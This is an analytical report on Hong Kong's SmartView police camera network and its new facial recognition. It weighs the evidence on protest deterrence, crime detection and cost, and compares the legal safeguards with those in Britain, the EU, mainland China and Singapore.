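Comparing the weeks before and after the launch of facial recognition would also miss anyone whom the cameras had already deterred. Deterrence depends on what people think the cameras can do, and some people thought in 2019 that lampposts could recognise them. Others may have assumed the same about SmartView long before the police switched the function on.

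Facial recognition probably makes protest somewhat less likely, especially when combined with a dense camera network and a real risk of punishment. Hong Kong now has all three, but facial recognition probably adds little deterrence today because the other deterrents are already so strong. It could matter more if a new grievance made people want to march again, since the mainland study found the clearest effect when conditions favoured unrest.

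Researchers could test whether this surveillance discourages protest if they had better data. If the police published when they first used face matching in each district, researchers could compare districts that got it earlier and later. They would also need a count of small protests, including those by one person, and the number of face searches connected with public gatherings. Without the number of searches, they could not tell people who stayed away out of fear from people whom the police stopped.

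Researchers could run an anonymous survey, tell a random half of participants about SmartView's face matching, and then ask everyone whether they would attend a lawful march. They should also ask how many other people participants would expect to see there, and include people who have stopped protesting. Even then, some participants might not answer honestly, as the experiment in Kazakhstan suggests.

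Researchers would get clearer results from cities where protests are still common. London's police first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). If the police announced its use before some marches but not before similar ones, researchers could compare turnout. The result would be only a rough guide to Hong Kong, where identified protesters may face much more serious charges.

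## Do the cameras solve or prevent crime?

The police credit SmartView with helping them solve 2,192 criminal cases and arrest 2,831 people between April 2024 and 31 October 2026. They switched on facial recognition sixteen days after that period ended, so apart from a few tests, these totals are evidence about the cameras without face matching.

### Why did the number of cases jump?

The police have released running totals at irregular intervals. The last column below gives the average number of new cases a month since the previous total.

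| Date | Cases so far | Arrests so far | New cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 97 | Not given | About 12 |
| July 2025 | 351 | 628 | About 34 |
| October 2025 | Over 480 | Over 840 | About 45 |
| January 2026 | 899 | Not given | About 120 |
| 31 October 2026 | 2,192 | 2,831 | About 144 |

Wong reported the December 2024 total. The July figures come from the OECD's *Hong Kong Police Expand AI Surveillance with Facial and License Plate Recognition*, an AI-written summary of Hong Kong press reports. The October 2025 figures come from a government news page, *District governance* (2025), the January total from the February paper for the Legislative Council, and the latest totals from Wen Wei Po.

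The police averaged about 41 cases a month up to January 2026 and about 144 a month afterwards. The increase began before January, with the pace more than doubling in the autumn of 2025.

New cameras can explain only part of the autumn jump. The network grew by roughly 16 percent, from about 9,500 cameras in mid-October 2025 to about 11,000 at the end of the year. The type of camera may matter more. By October the police had connected more than 5,000 cameras belonging to other bodies. They planned to add ten public housing estates, three cross-harbour tunnels, four immigration control points and seven National Games venues by the end of the year, according to *District governance*. They had also started using number plate recognition in July. Detectives may have needed a few months to get used to these tools, which would explain why the jump came in the autumn.

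The cases also seem to have become smaller. Up to October 2025 the police made about 1.75 arrests per case. Over the following year they added about 1,700 cases but only about 2,000 arrests, or 1.16 per case. This could mean that the police first used SmartView for gang fights and other serious crimes with several suspects, and now use it for routine offences by one person. In January 2026, for example, they used it to arrest a man in Kwun Tong who had put a toy car's number plate on an electric vehicle, according to a headline on unwire.hk.

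A change in how the police count cases could also explain why cases rose faster than arrests. They might, for example, have begun to count every case in which an officer looked at SmartView footage, or to count each of a serial thief's ten thefts separately. Wider routine use is probably the main cause, but the police do not seem to have explained the jump or published their counting rule, so nobody outside the force can check.

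### What does "assisted" mean?

The government told the Legislative Council that SmartView had "assisted" the police in "detecting" cases, which in police language means solving them. "Assisted" could describe a robbery that detectives solved only because a camera showed the robber's route home, or one in which the victim named the attacker and the footage merely confirmed it. The totals also don't show how many of the people arrested were later charged or convicted.

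The most important missing number is how many of these cases the police would have solved without SmartView. For some types of crime, they would probably have solved most of them. The police solved 74 percent of robberies in the year before SmartView began. Hong Kong had 26 homicides in 2025, excluding the deaths in the Wang Fuk Court fire, which the police classed as manslaughter. Sixteen involved domestic or family violence, and the police solved 25 of the 26, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025*.

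Officials often mention murder when they describe SmartView's successes, but in a murder case the cameras are more likely to affect how soon the police make an arrest than whether they make one. Faster arrests still matter because they give offenders less time to flee or hurt anyone else. The Hong Kong Police Force reported that officers caught the offenders in some homicides and robberies within hours.

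SmartView plays a part in only a small share of the city's criminal cases. The police recorded 89,137 crimes in 2025 and solved 30.3 percent of them, or about 27,000. Their count of SmartView cases rose by about 800 between December 2024 and January 2026, equal to roughly 3 percent of the crimes solved in 2025 and less than 1 percent of those recorded. The share of recorded crimes has since grown. The count rose by almost 1,300 in the nine months to October 2026, equal to about 2 percent of the 68,015 crimes the government reported for January to September in *首三季罪案升2.1%* (2026).

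The overall detection rate has barely changed. It was 31.1 percent in 2023, before the first cameras, according to the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *Law and Order*, then 30.4 percent in 2024 and 30.3 percent in 2025. This does not show that the cameras fail, because nearly half of recorded crimes are frauds, mostly by telephone or online, where street cameras rarely help. Even if the police could have solved none of the 800 cases without SmartView, those cases would have raised the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

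The detection rate for violent crime rose 7 points to 58.7 percent in 2025, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *Operations*. But the number of violent crimes the police solved seems to have fallen, from about 5,400 to about 5,200. The rate rose because recorded violent crime fell faster, from 10,485 cases to 8,823. Blackmail, which the police count as violent crime, fell by 1,357 cases. Most of it is "naked chat" blackmail, in which criminals threaten to release intimate videos of the victim. These cases are usually hard to solve, so having fewer of them raises the detection rate even if cameras have no effect.

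### Did the cameras reduce street crime?

In February 2026 the police compared street crime in 2025 with the year from April 2023 to March 2024, just before SmartView began. These are the eight offences for which the Hong Kong Government's *Comparison of Street Crime Detection Rates and Figures* (2026) gives both a count and a detection rate.

| Offence | Cases before | Cases in 2025 | Change | Solved before | Solved in 2025 |
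|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickpocketing | 284 | 80 | −72% | 26.6% | 36.5% |
| Theft from vehicles | 579 | 369 | −36% | 28.8% | 41.8% |
| Robbery | 43 | 29 | −33% | 74.2% | 90.9% |
| Snatching | 48 | 33 | −31% | 54.8% | 77.6% |
| Wounding and serious assault | 1,196 | 997 | −17% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Criminal damage | 871 | 741 | −15% | 21.9% | 34.5% |
| Miscellaneous theft | 2,505 | 2,136 | −15% | 20.6% | 30.6% |
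| Indecent assault | 198 | 172 | −13% | 74.3% | 78.9% |

With arson and missing vehicles included, street crime fell 19 percent, from 6,193 cases to 5,002. The government concluded that SmartView had a "highly positive impact" on preventing and solving crime. The figures are encouraging, but they can't support such a firm conclusion.

Crimes the cameras could hardly have affected also fell. Shop theft, which happens indoors and mostly out of the cameras' view, fell by 9.6 percent in 2025, and miscellaneous theft fell by 9.7 percent. Burglary fell by a third, which the police credited partly to drones. Several traditional crimes were already well below their 2018 levels in 2023, as the Hong Kong Security Bureau noted, so part of the later fall may continue an older trend.

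The results also depend on the choice of baseline. Missing vehicles fell 3 percent in the police comparison, but rose 13 percent citywide between 2024 and 2025, while the police were installing thousands of cameras.

The detection rates have a different flaw, which is that they seem to cover many crimes that happened nowhere near a street camera. The 90.9 percent rate for robbery cannot come from the 29 street robberies, because solving 26 would give 89.7 percent and solving 27 would give 93.1 percent. It does match 60 out of 66, and 66 is the number of robberies in the whole city in 2025, indoors and outdoors. The rate for indecent assault also matches the citywide one.

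The falls in robbery and snatching could also be luck, because these crimes are so rare in Hong Kong that changes this large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The falls in pickpocketing and theft from vehicles are much too large to be chance, but the cameras may not have caused them.

The more recent figures are just as hard to interpret. In the first nine months of 2026 violent crime fell by 6.9 percent, and robbery and snatching reached record lows. Total crime rose by 2.1 percent because fraud rose by 7.9 percent. Excluding fraud, crime fell by about 3 percent, which could be due to the cameras, the older trend or both.

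### What controlled studies found

A better study also follows similar places that got no cameras. Researchers can then calculate a relative effect:

relative effect = (crimes before, with cameras × crimes after, without cameras) ÷ (crimes after, with cameras × crimes before, without cameras)

Suppose crime falls from 100 cases to 80 on streets with new cameras, and from 100 to 90 on similar streets without them. The relative effect is (100 × 90) ÷ (80 × 100) = 1.125. Without cameras, the streets that got them would probably have had 90 cases, so the cameras prevented about ten, or 11 percent. A before-and-after comparison of those streets alone would have put the number prevented at twenty.

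*CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of CCTV from four decades. On average, crime fell by 13 percent in places with cameras compared with places without them.

| Where or what | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Car parks | 37% |
| Residential areas | 12% |
| City centres and public transport | No clear effect |
| Drug crime | 20% |
| Vehicle crime and property crime | 14% each |
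| Violent crime | No clear effect |

These results make some of the police claims more believable than others. Cameras could well have reduced theft from parked cars, but they are less likely to explain much of the 17 percent fall in wounding and serious assault. SmartView's first cameras also went up in busy districts that resemble the city centres where the evidence is weak. However, most of the schemes in the review were small, and none was a citywide network of 60,000 cameras.

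The review also found larger effects where staff actively watched the footage than where the cameras only recorded it. This is a reason to think face matching could help, since live alerts automate some of that watching. But face matching can only flag people who are already on a watchlist, while human operators can notice a fight starting or a man trying car doors.

*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2021) examined new cameras in Medellín, Colombia. The city had placed them almost at random, which allowed an unusually fair comparison between places with and without cameras. Crime and arrests both fell near the cameras, and crime did not seem to move to neighbouring streets. The city had not hired more people to watch the cameras, and prosecutors could not use the footage, so the researchers concluded that the cameras had deterred offenders. Cameras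 that deter crime may therefore lead to fewer arrests, so SmartView's rising arrest total is a poor measure of prevention.

The evidence that cameras help to solve crimes is stronger. In *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (2017), Ashby examined 251,195 crimes recorded by Britain's railway police over five years. Investigators had footage in 45 percent of cases and found it useful in 29 percent. Where it was useful, they were more likely to solve almost every type of crime. That may be partly because detectives look harder for footage in cases they expect to solve. But Hong Kong's stations are a similar setting, and Ashby's results suggest that the cameras did help in many of SmartView's 2,192 cases.

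### What has face matching added?

Very little evidence exists so far. The police have described two successes from their tests. They said they found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half in October 2026, and that they arrested a robbery suspect. It is not clear whether face matching has led to any arrests since the launch.

An hour and a half is fast, and finding someone with dementia that quickly could prevent a death. But the police have not said how long such searches usually take without the software, so there is no baseline for comparison. Officers might have found this person just as quickly by checking the care home's own cameras and the nearest bus stops.

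Research from elsewhere is limited too. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), by Johnson and colleagues, compares changes in violent crime across 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. Homicide and other serious violence fell more in cities whose police adopted facial recognition than in the others. But cities chose when to adopt it, and they may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time. American police in those years also used the software mostly to identify people in photographs, a use the Hong Kong police have not announced.

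Live facial recognition has had very uneven results in Britain. According to *倫敦車站人臉識別試半年 掃 50 萬人零拘捕、燒 32 萬英鎊 成效成疑* (arthur, 2026), the London railway police's trial cost £320,786 and led to no arrests. The Metropolitan Police's Croydon pilot scanned a similar number of faces and led to 173 arrests. Error rates can't explain a gap that large. The results probably depend much more on who is on the watchlist and whether those people use the street or station being scanned. Neither trial measured whether crime fell.

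### What the government's cost table leaves out

According to the government's analysis, the next two phases of SmartView would cost HK$5.69 billion over eleven years and save HK$178 million, about 3 percent of the cost.

| 2026–27 to 2036–37 | HK$ million |
|---|---|
| One-off spending | 4,066 |
| Running costs | 1,305 |
| Time of existing staff | 323 |
| **Total cost** | **5,694** |
| Savings | 178 |
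| **Net cost** | **5,517** |

The savings are HK$19.7 million a year from 2028–29, mostly the value of time that officers would otherwise spend searching and watching footage. They are "notional" because the police will not cut any posts, and officers will use the hours saved for other work.

By these figures, running the project takes HK$323 million of staff time and saves only HK$178 million. That is hard to reconcile with the police argument, reported by The Standard, that reviewing footage by hand takes huge amounts of manpower. The savings estimate may be conservative, or it may leave out face matching, which the government did not mention in the paper. Officers may also use the saved time to review footage in cases they would once have dropped, a benefit that would not appear as a saving.

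The table covers only money and staff time within the government. Officials described the other benefits as deterring crime, solving it faster and managing crowds safely, but did not estimate their value in money. They also did not count help in emergencies, although the police used the cameras to check roads and transport hubs after Super Typhoon Ragasa in 2025 and shared pictures with the drainage department. The table also leaves out the loss of privacy.

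The government has no controlled estimate of how much crime the cameras prevent, which it would need to put a monetary value on that prevention. As a rough calculation, if the new cameras cut street crime by 13 percent, the average in the review by Piza and colleagues, there would be 650 fewer crimes a year than the 2025 level of about 5,000. At the net cost of about HK$500 million a year, each crime prevented would cost about HK$770,000, or roughly £75,000.

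*The Economic and Social Costs of Crime* (Heeks and colleagues, 2018), a report for Britain's Home Office, estimated that a robbery cost society about £11,000 and a homicide about £3.2 million. At those values, SmartView would not pay for itself by preventing thefts and robberies alone. Even if each of the 650 prevented crimes had cost as much as a robbery, covering the system's net cost would also require preventing about 13 deaths a year through faster arrests, safer crowds or finding missing people in time. The government has not published an estimate of how often any of these would happen.

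#### How the police could find out

The police plan to add more than 20,000 cameras a year until 2028. Because they can't install them all at once, they could list similar sites, draw lots to decide which get cameras first, and compare crime at the early and late sites. Without a lottery, the police would tend to choose places that have just had a bad year, where crime would probably fall anyway. Researchers should also count crime a few streets away, in case offenders move there. They should focus on common offences such as theft and criminal damage, since robbery is too rare to show a clear effect.

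Face matching needs a separate test because the cameras will already be in place. The police could randomly choose half of eligible non-urgent cases, such as old burglaries, for a face search and investigate the rest in the usual way. They could then compare how many cases in each group ended in a charge, how many hours officers spent, and how many innocent people they investigated.

Withholding a search for a missing person with dementia just to test the software would be wrong, but the police could record how long every such search takes and whether the software or someone else found the person first. They could then compare the times with similar cases from before the launch. They would have to publish the failures along with the successes.

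## How do other places control police facial recognition?

The Hong Kong police have long defended SmartView by citing the use of street cameras elsewhere. In February 2024 Raymond Siu, then police commissioner, called them a "very common measure" overseas and cited 7.3 million in the United Kingdom, the South China Morning Post reported. In June 2026 the force's SmartView page still listed Britain, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Japan, mainland China and Macao as places that use such cameras widely and effectively.

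Street cameras are common, as Siu said. Johnny Ng, a legislator, suggested at the time that the police look at other places' practices and tell the public how long they would keep footage and whether the cameras could identify faces. The police leaflet from that year compares only the number of cameras.

### How dense would the network be?

The first four rows below come from the Hong Kong Police Force's leaflet. The last two use an area of about 1,111 square kilometres, which the force's figures imply.

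| Place | Cameras | Whose cameras | Per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2022 | 7,300,000 | Estimate for all owners | 30.4 |
| Singapore, 2021 | 90,000 | Police | 128.6 |
| Macao, 2023 | 1,700 | Police | 53.1 |
| Hong Kong, 2024 target | 2,000 | Police | 1.8 |
| Hong Kong, end of 2025 | About 11,000 | Police and connected | 10 |
| Hong Kong, 2028 plan | About 60,000 | Police and connected | 54 |

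The British figure does not belong in this table. It counts cameras in shops, offices and homes, most of which the police cannot watch, and averages them over a country that is mostly farmland. Counting private cameras would raise Hong Kong's density too.

Singapore and Macao are fairer comparisons. With 60,000 cameras, Hong Kong would have about the same density as Macao and less than half of Singapore's. Singapore's police plan to have 200,000 cameras by 2030, according to the South China Morning Post, or about 286 per square kilometre. But roughly three-quarters of Hong Kong's land is hillside, country park or other land that isn't built on. If nearly all the cameras go in the built-up quarter, the density there would be about 215 per square kilometre, so camera density in areas like Mong Kok might be much closer to Singapore's than the table suggests.

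Hong Kong's plan is therefore large but not unusual for a rich Asian city. However, the numbers don't show what the police are allowed to do with the cameras.

### Is SmartView joining Beijing's "Sharp Eyes"?

Biometric Update reported in 2025 that the Hong Kong police were integrating their cameras with Sharp Eyes, a mainland programme to extend video surveillance across public spaces. This was probably a translation error. SmartView's Chinese name, 銳眼, literally means "sharp eyes", but the mainland programme has a different Chinese name, 雪亮工程, roughly the "bright as snow project", which comes from a saying about the eyes of the masses.

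The article's details fit SmartView. The cameras it lists belong to Hong Kong's railway and its transport, housing and leisure departments, and its total of 292 solved cases by April 2025 fits the police's running count. The article also says it is unclear how Sharp Eyes works in Hong Kong. The OECD's AI-written summary makes a similar mistake, calling the system "Sharp Eye" above a list of Chinese headlines about 銳眼.

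No public document appears to show a data link between SmartView and a mainland police system. Officials have described connections only to cameras in Hong Kong. Biometric Update reported that the police piloted facial recognition in late 2024 in Chung Ying Street, on the border with Shenzhen, but the location alone is not evidence of a shared database.

The police could still share footage or search results in individual cases without connecting the two systems. Section 33 of the Privacy Ordinance would restrict transfers of personal data out of Hong Kong, but it has never come into force. The police do not appear to have said whether they would run a face search at a mainland agency's request.

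### What mainland China's 2025 rules ask of the police

Two sets of national rules took effect in mainland China in 2025. Neither applies in Hong Kong.

Chinese State Council regulations on public security video systems came into force on 1 April. They make local governments responsible for cameras on main roads and squares. Operators of places such as shopping centres must install cameras in areas that matter for public safety, whereas malls in Hong Kong can choose whether to connect theirs. The regulations also ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms, toilets and changing rooms, and require clear signs.

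Officials who view or obtain footage for law enforcement must act within the powers and procedures set by other laws, keep the footage confidential and do only what their duties require. The regulations do not require a judge's approval or limit police use of footage to serious crimes. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete it once it has served its purpose. Hong Kong's police treat a similar period as a maximum for ordinary footage.

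The second set of rules, on facial recognition, came into force on 1 June. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security. Face-recognition equipment in a public place must be necessary for public security and have a conspicuous sign. Organisations must assess the effect on people's privacy, keep face data no longer than necessary, and register with the authorities if they store the faces of 100,000 people or more.

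These rules restrain hotels and property managers much more than the police, who don't need consent to process personal data for their legal duties. The Ministry of Public Security also helped write the facial recognition rules and supervises public video systems nationwide, so the police are both the main regulator of these systems and one of their biggest users.

### Britain

#### The Bridges judgment

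Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after the force scanned crowds there with live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had left its officers too much discretion over who could be on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarised the reasoning in the earlier case. Suspects and vulnerable people were clear enough categories, but the force could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which was too vague. The force also had no criteria for choosing locations. Data protection law and a general requirement that each use be necessary for policing could not fill these gaps.

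The Court of Appeal did not object to the scanning itself. It judged the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist to be negligible, and gave that effect no extra weight for the size of the crowd. But it called the automatic, almost instant deletion of unmatched data "crucial".

Bridges also won on discrimination, because South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The court said this secrecy might be understandable but did not release the force from its duty to check.

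#### What London's police may do now

The Met published a new policy in September 2024. According to Holgate and Farbey, it permits live facial recognition in three situations:

- In a hotspot for crime or missing people. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London.
- To protect critical infrastructure, or a public event that faces a likely threat to safety.
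- At a place where specific intelligence suggests that a sought person will be.

The policy lists who may go on a watchlist in each situation. At a crime hotspot, this includes people wanted by the courts and those suspected of serious crimes. Officers can add people suspected of less serious crimes only if the area is a hotspot for that kind of crime.

British police officers who want to use facial recognition must apply in writing to an authorising officer, usually a superintendent or above, according to the College of Policing, which sets their professional standards. The authorising officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work. They must also consider whether the cameras could discourage a lawful protest, and treat sites such as clinics, schools and places of worship as sensitive.

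If a face does not set off an alert, the system deletes its template immediately. The police delete watchlists within 24 hours and footage, with some exceptions, within 31 days. They normally announce where they will use the cameras and put up signs there. Under the policy, officers should not arrest someone on the basis of an alert alone.

Officers stopped Shaun Thompson after the software mistook him for his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy in court. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, dismissed the case in April 2026. They found that the policy's rules on purposes, people and places, taken together, gave enough protection against arbitrary decisions.

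The High Court's ruling in favour of the Met was narrow, because the claimants accepted that the force could use the technology and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. This left significant questions unanswered, according to Page (2026) in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that it was set to go to appeal.

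#### More cameras, and a law on the way

British police are using facial recognition more while the government writes new rules for it. At least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by December 2025, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government guide. SC Media reported that London's Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, following a trial of lamppost cameras in Croydon.

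Every police force in England and Wales also searches recorded images, usually to identify an unknown suspect by comparing their picture with photographs of people who have been arrested. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national database, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). SmartView's announced use is instead to start with a face and find where that person went.

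The Home Office conceded in the consultation that the present law is a "patchwork". It said a Croydon resident would typically need to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed local policies to understand why the police may scan faces on their high street. Unlike those documents, the equivalent police guideline in Hong Kong is not public.

On 4 November 2026, the day before Hong Kong's launch briefing, the British government announced plans for a law specifically on police facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), officers could use the technology only when they believed wanted people might be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and forces would have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias. The government also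 said crime in the Croydon trial area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, but gave no figure for a comparison area.

None of this is law yet, and by 17 November the government had not put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. For now, the rules on whom police may search for and where come mainly from police policy.

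### The European Union

The European Union has gone further and banned most live identification by police. Its AI Act prohibits them from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- To search for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- To prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack that is a real and present or foreseeable threat.
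- To find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape, kidnapping and drug trafficking. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The ban has applied since February 2025. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the software.

Even for these purposes, police can use live identification only if their country has a law allowing it. They also need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once, but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to the national data protection authority and the regulator that supervises AI products.

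If these rules applied in Hong Kong, the police could use the live alert for a lost person with dementia, with a judge's approval. They could also search for an armed robber, since the list includes "organised or armed robbery", but probably not for someone who had snatched a phone. They could not use a live alert to find a person suspected only of seditious graffiti unless they could show a threat to someone's safety.

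#### Searches of recordings

The AI Act is less strict about retrospective searches. When police search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must get approval from a court or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. A court must be able to review the decision. Police do not need this approval when they first try to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, such as a still from the scene.

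Each search must also concern a specific offence. Police may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a real threat or a missing person. The Act sets no fixed time limit for keeping unmatched faces, but separate EU law allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Keeping templates of ordinary passers-by for six months would therefore be very hard to justify.

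The rules on retrospective identification were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 as part of a wider package of amendments. The package did not lift the ban on live identification. Until the postponed rules apply, police searches of recordings depend on national law and the data protection rules.

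### Singapore

Singapore is the closest comparison in size. It is a dense city of about six million people with a large network of police cameras. Its police have publicly said they delete footage after 31 days unless they need it for an investigation, according to the South China Morning Post.

Singapore does not appear to have a specific law on police facial recognition, or a public rule on who must approve a search. Its Personal Data Protection Act does not apply to government agencies. A separate law punishes officials who misuse government data, and internal government rules cover other aspects of how agencies handle it. Hong Kong's privacy law is stronger in this respect, because it binds the police and lets an outside regulator investigate them.

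Singapore also shows that a government's promise to limit its use of data may not hold. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers told residents that TraceTogether, a contact-tracing system, would use their data only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law the next month that limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. One party also dominates Singapore's legislature, so Hong Kong would not need British-style politics to pass a similar limit.

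### How Hong Kong compares

| | Hong Kong | London, live use | EU, live use | Mainland China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General police duties | Common law, several statutes and a published policy | AI Act and a national law | National regulations and data protection law | General police powers |
| Who approves | Inspector or above | Usually a superintendent or above | Court or independent authority | No outside approval required | No published rule |
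| Who may be sought | Crime suspects and high-risk missing people | People in categories listed for each kind of operation | Missing people, certain victims, serious threats and suspects in listed crimes | Anyone the police need to find for their legal duties | No published list |
| Unmatched faces | Unclear; face data up to 180 days | Deleted immediately | No fixed period, but storage must be strictly necessary | No longer than necessary | Not published |
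| Who inspects | The police; the Privacy Commissioner can investigate | Data protection regulator, police inspectorate and Biometrics Commissioner | Data protection and AI regulators | Police and the internet regulator | The government itself |

Hong Kong is stricter than London in one way. Its police say a supervisor must approve each use, while a superintendent in London can approve a single operation that looks for about 17,000 people.

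Some of the rules are similar across cities. London, Singapore and Hong Kong all keep ordinary footage for about a month. Police in Hong Kong and London also promise that an officer will check a match before anyone acts on it.

Hong Kong's biggest weakness is in how it handles face data from people the police aren't looking for. In London, the system deletes an unmatched face template before anyone could use it for another search. The Hong Kong police have not made clear whether SmartView's 180-day data includes passers-by. If it does, Hong Kong lacks the safeguard that the Court of Appeal called crucial in *Bridges*. If it doesn't, Hong Kong's rule could be close to London's.

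The limits on whom police can search for are also weak, since a suspect in any crime qualifies. Hong Kong's officers must choose cameras that suit their investigation, but they do not have to show that the area has a crime problem. That makes sense for tracing a suspect's route, which could cross any district, but less so for a live alert that runs for weeks.

Macao, like Hong Kong, is a special administrative region of China, and it has had a law on video surveillance in public places since 2012. Hong Kong's political status therefore does not rule out a similar law.

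### Why the same rule can mean different things

A rule has more force if people outside the police can find out when officers break it. Thompson and Carlo's case put the Met's match threshold on the public record. Holgate and Farbey recorded that the force had raised it from 0.6 to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. Hong Kong's police have not published their match threshold.

Litigation can also change police policy without a final ruling. When Thompson first sued, over the Met's earlier policy, the force accepted that parts of it were unclear, replaced it and paid him a settlement. The force had decided to review the policy before he sued, so the case was not the only cause, but it gave the police a strong reason to write clearer limits.

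Courts in mainland China have also protected people from facial recognition, though mostly when businesses used it. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the face data of Guo Bing, a law lecturer who had refused to have his face scanned to enter. A similar case against the police would be much harder to win, because the courts and the police answer to the same Communist Party leadership.

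EU membership does not guarantee strict limits either. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it easier to ban Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned one. Digital rights groups argued that this use of facial recognition broke the AI Act. A very large crowd still marched in Budapest that June. Enforcing the Act against a government that disagrees with it could take years.

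Legislatures also help control police facial recognition. Britain's government consulted the public on its new law for ten weeks and surveyed 3,920 adults, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Two in three people supported police use of facial recognition, though many worried about misuse and mistakes. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology and will ask whether the tools deliver the promised benefits, according to its *New inquiry* (2026). Hong Kong's legislature had no opposition party to press such questions when it funded SmartView.

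Hong Kong's courts could still hear a case like Bridges. They don't have to follow British judgments but often consider them, and the city's Bill of Rights protects privacy in similar terms. A claimant could argue that SmartView's two-part test resembles the general necessity requirement that failed in South Wales. The first difficulty would be getting the police guideline, because a judge can't decide whether its rules on people and places are clear enough without seeing them.
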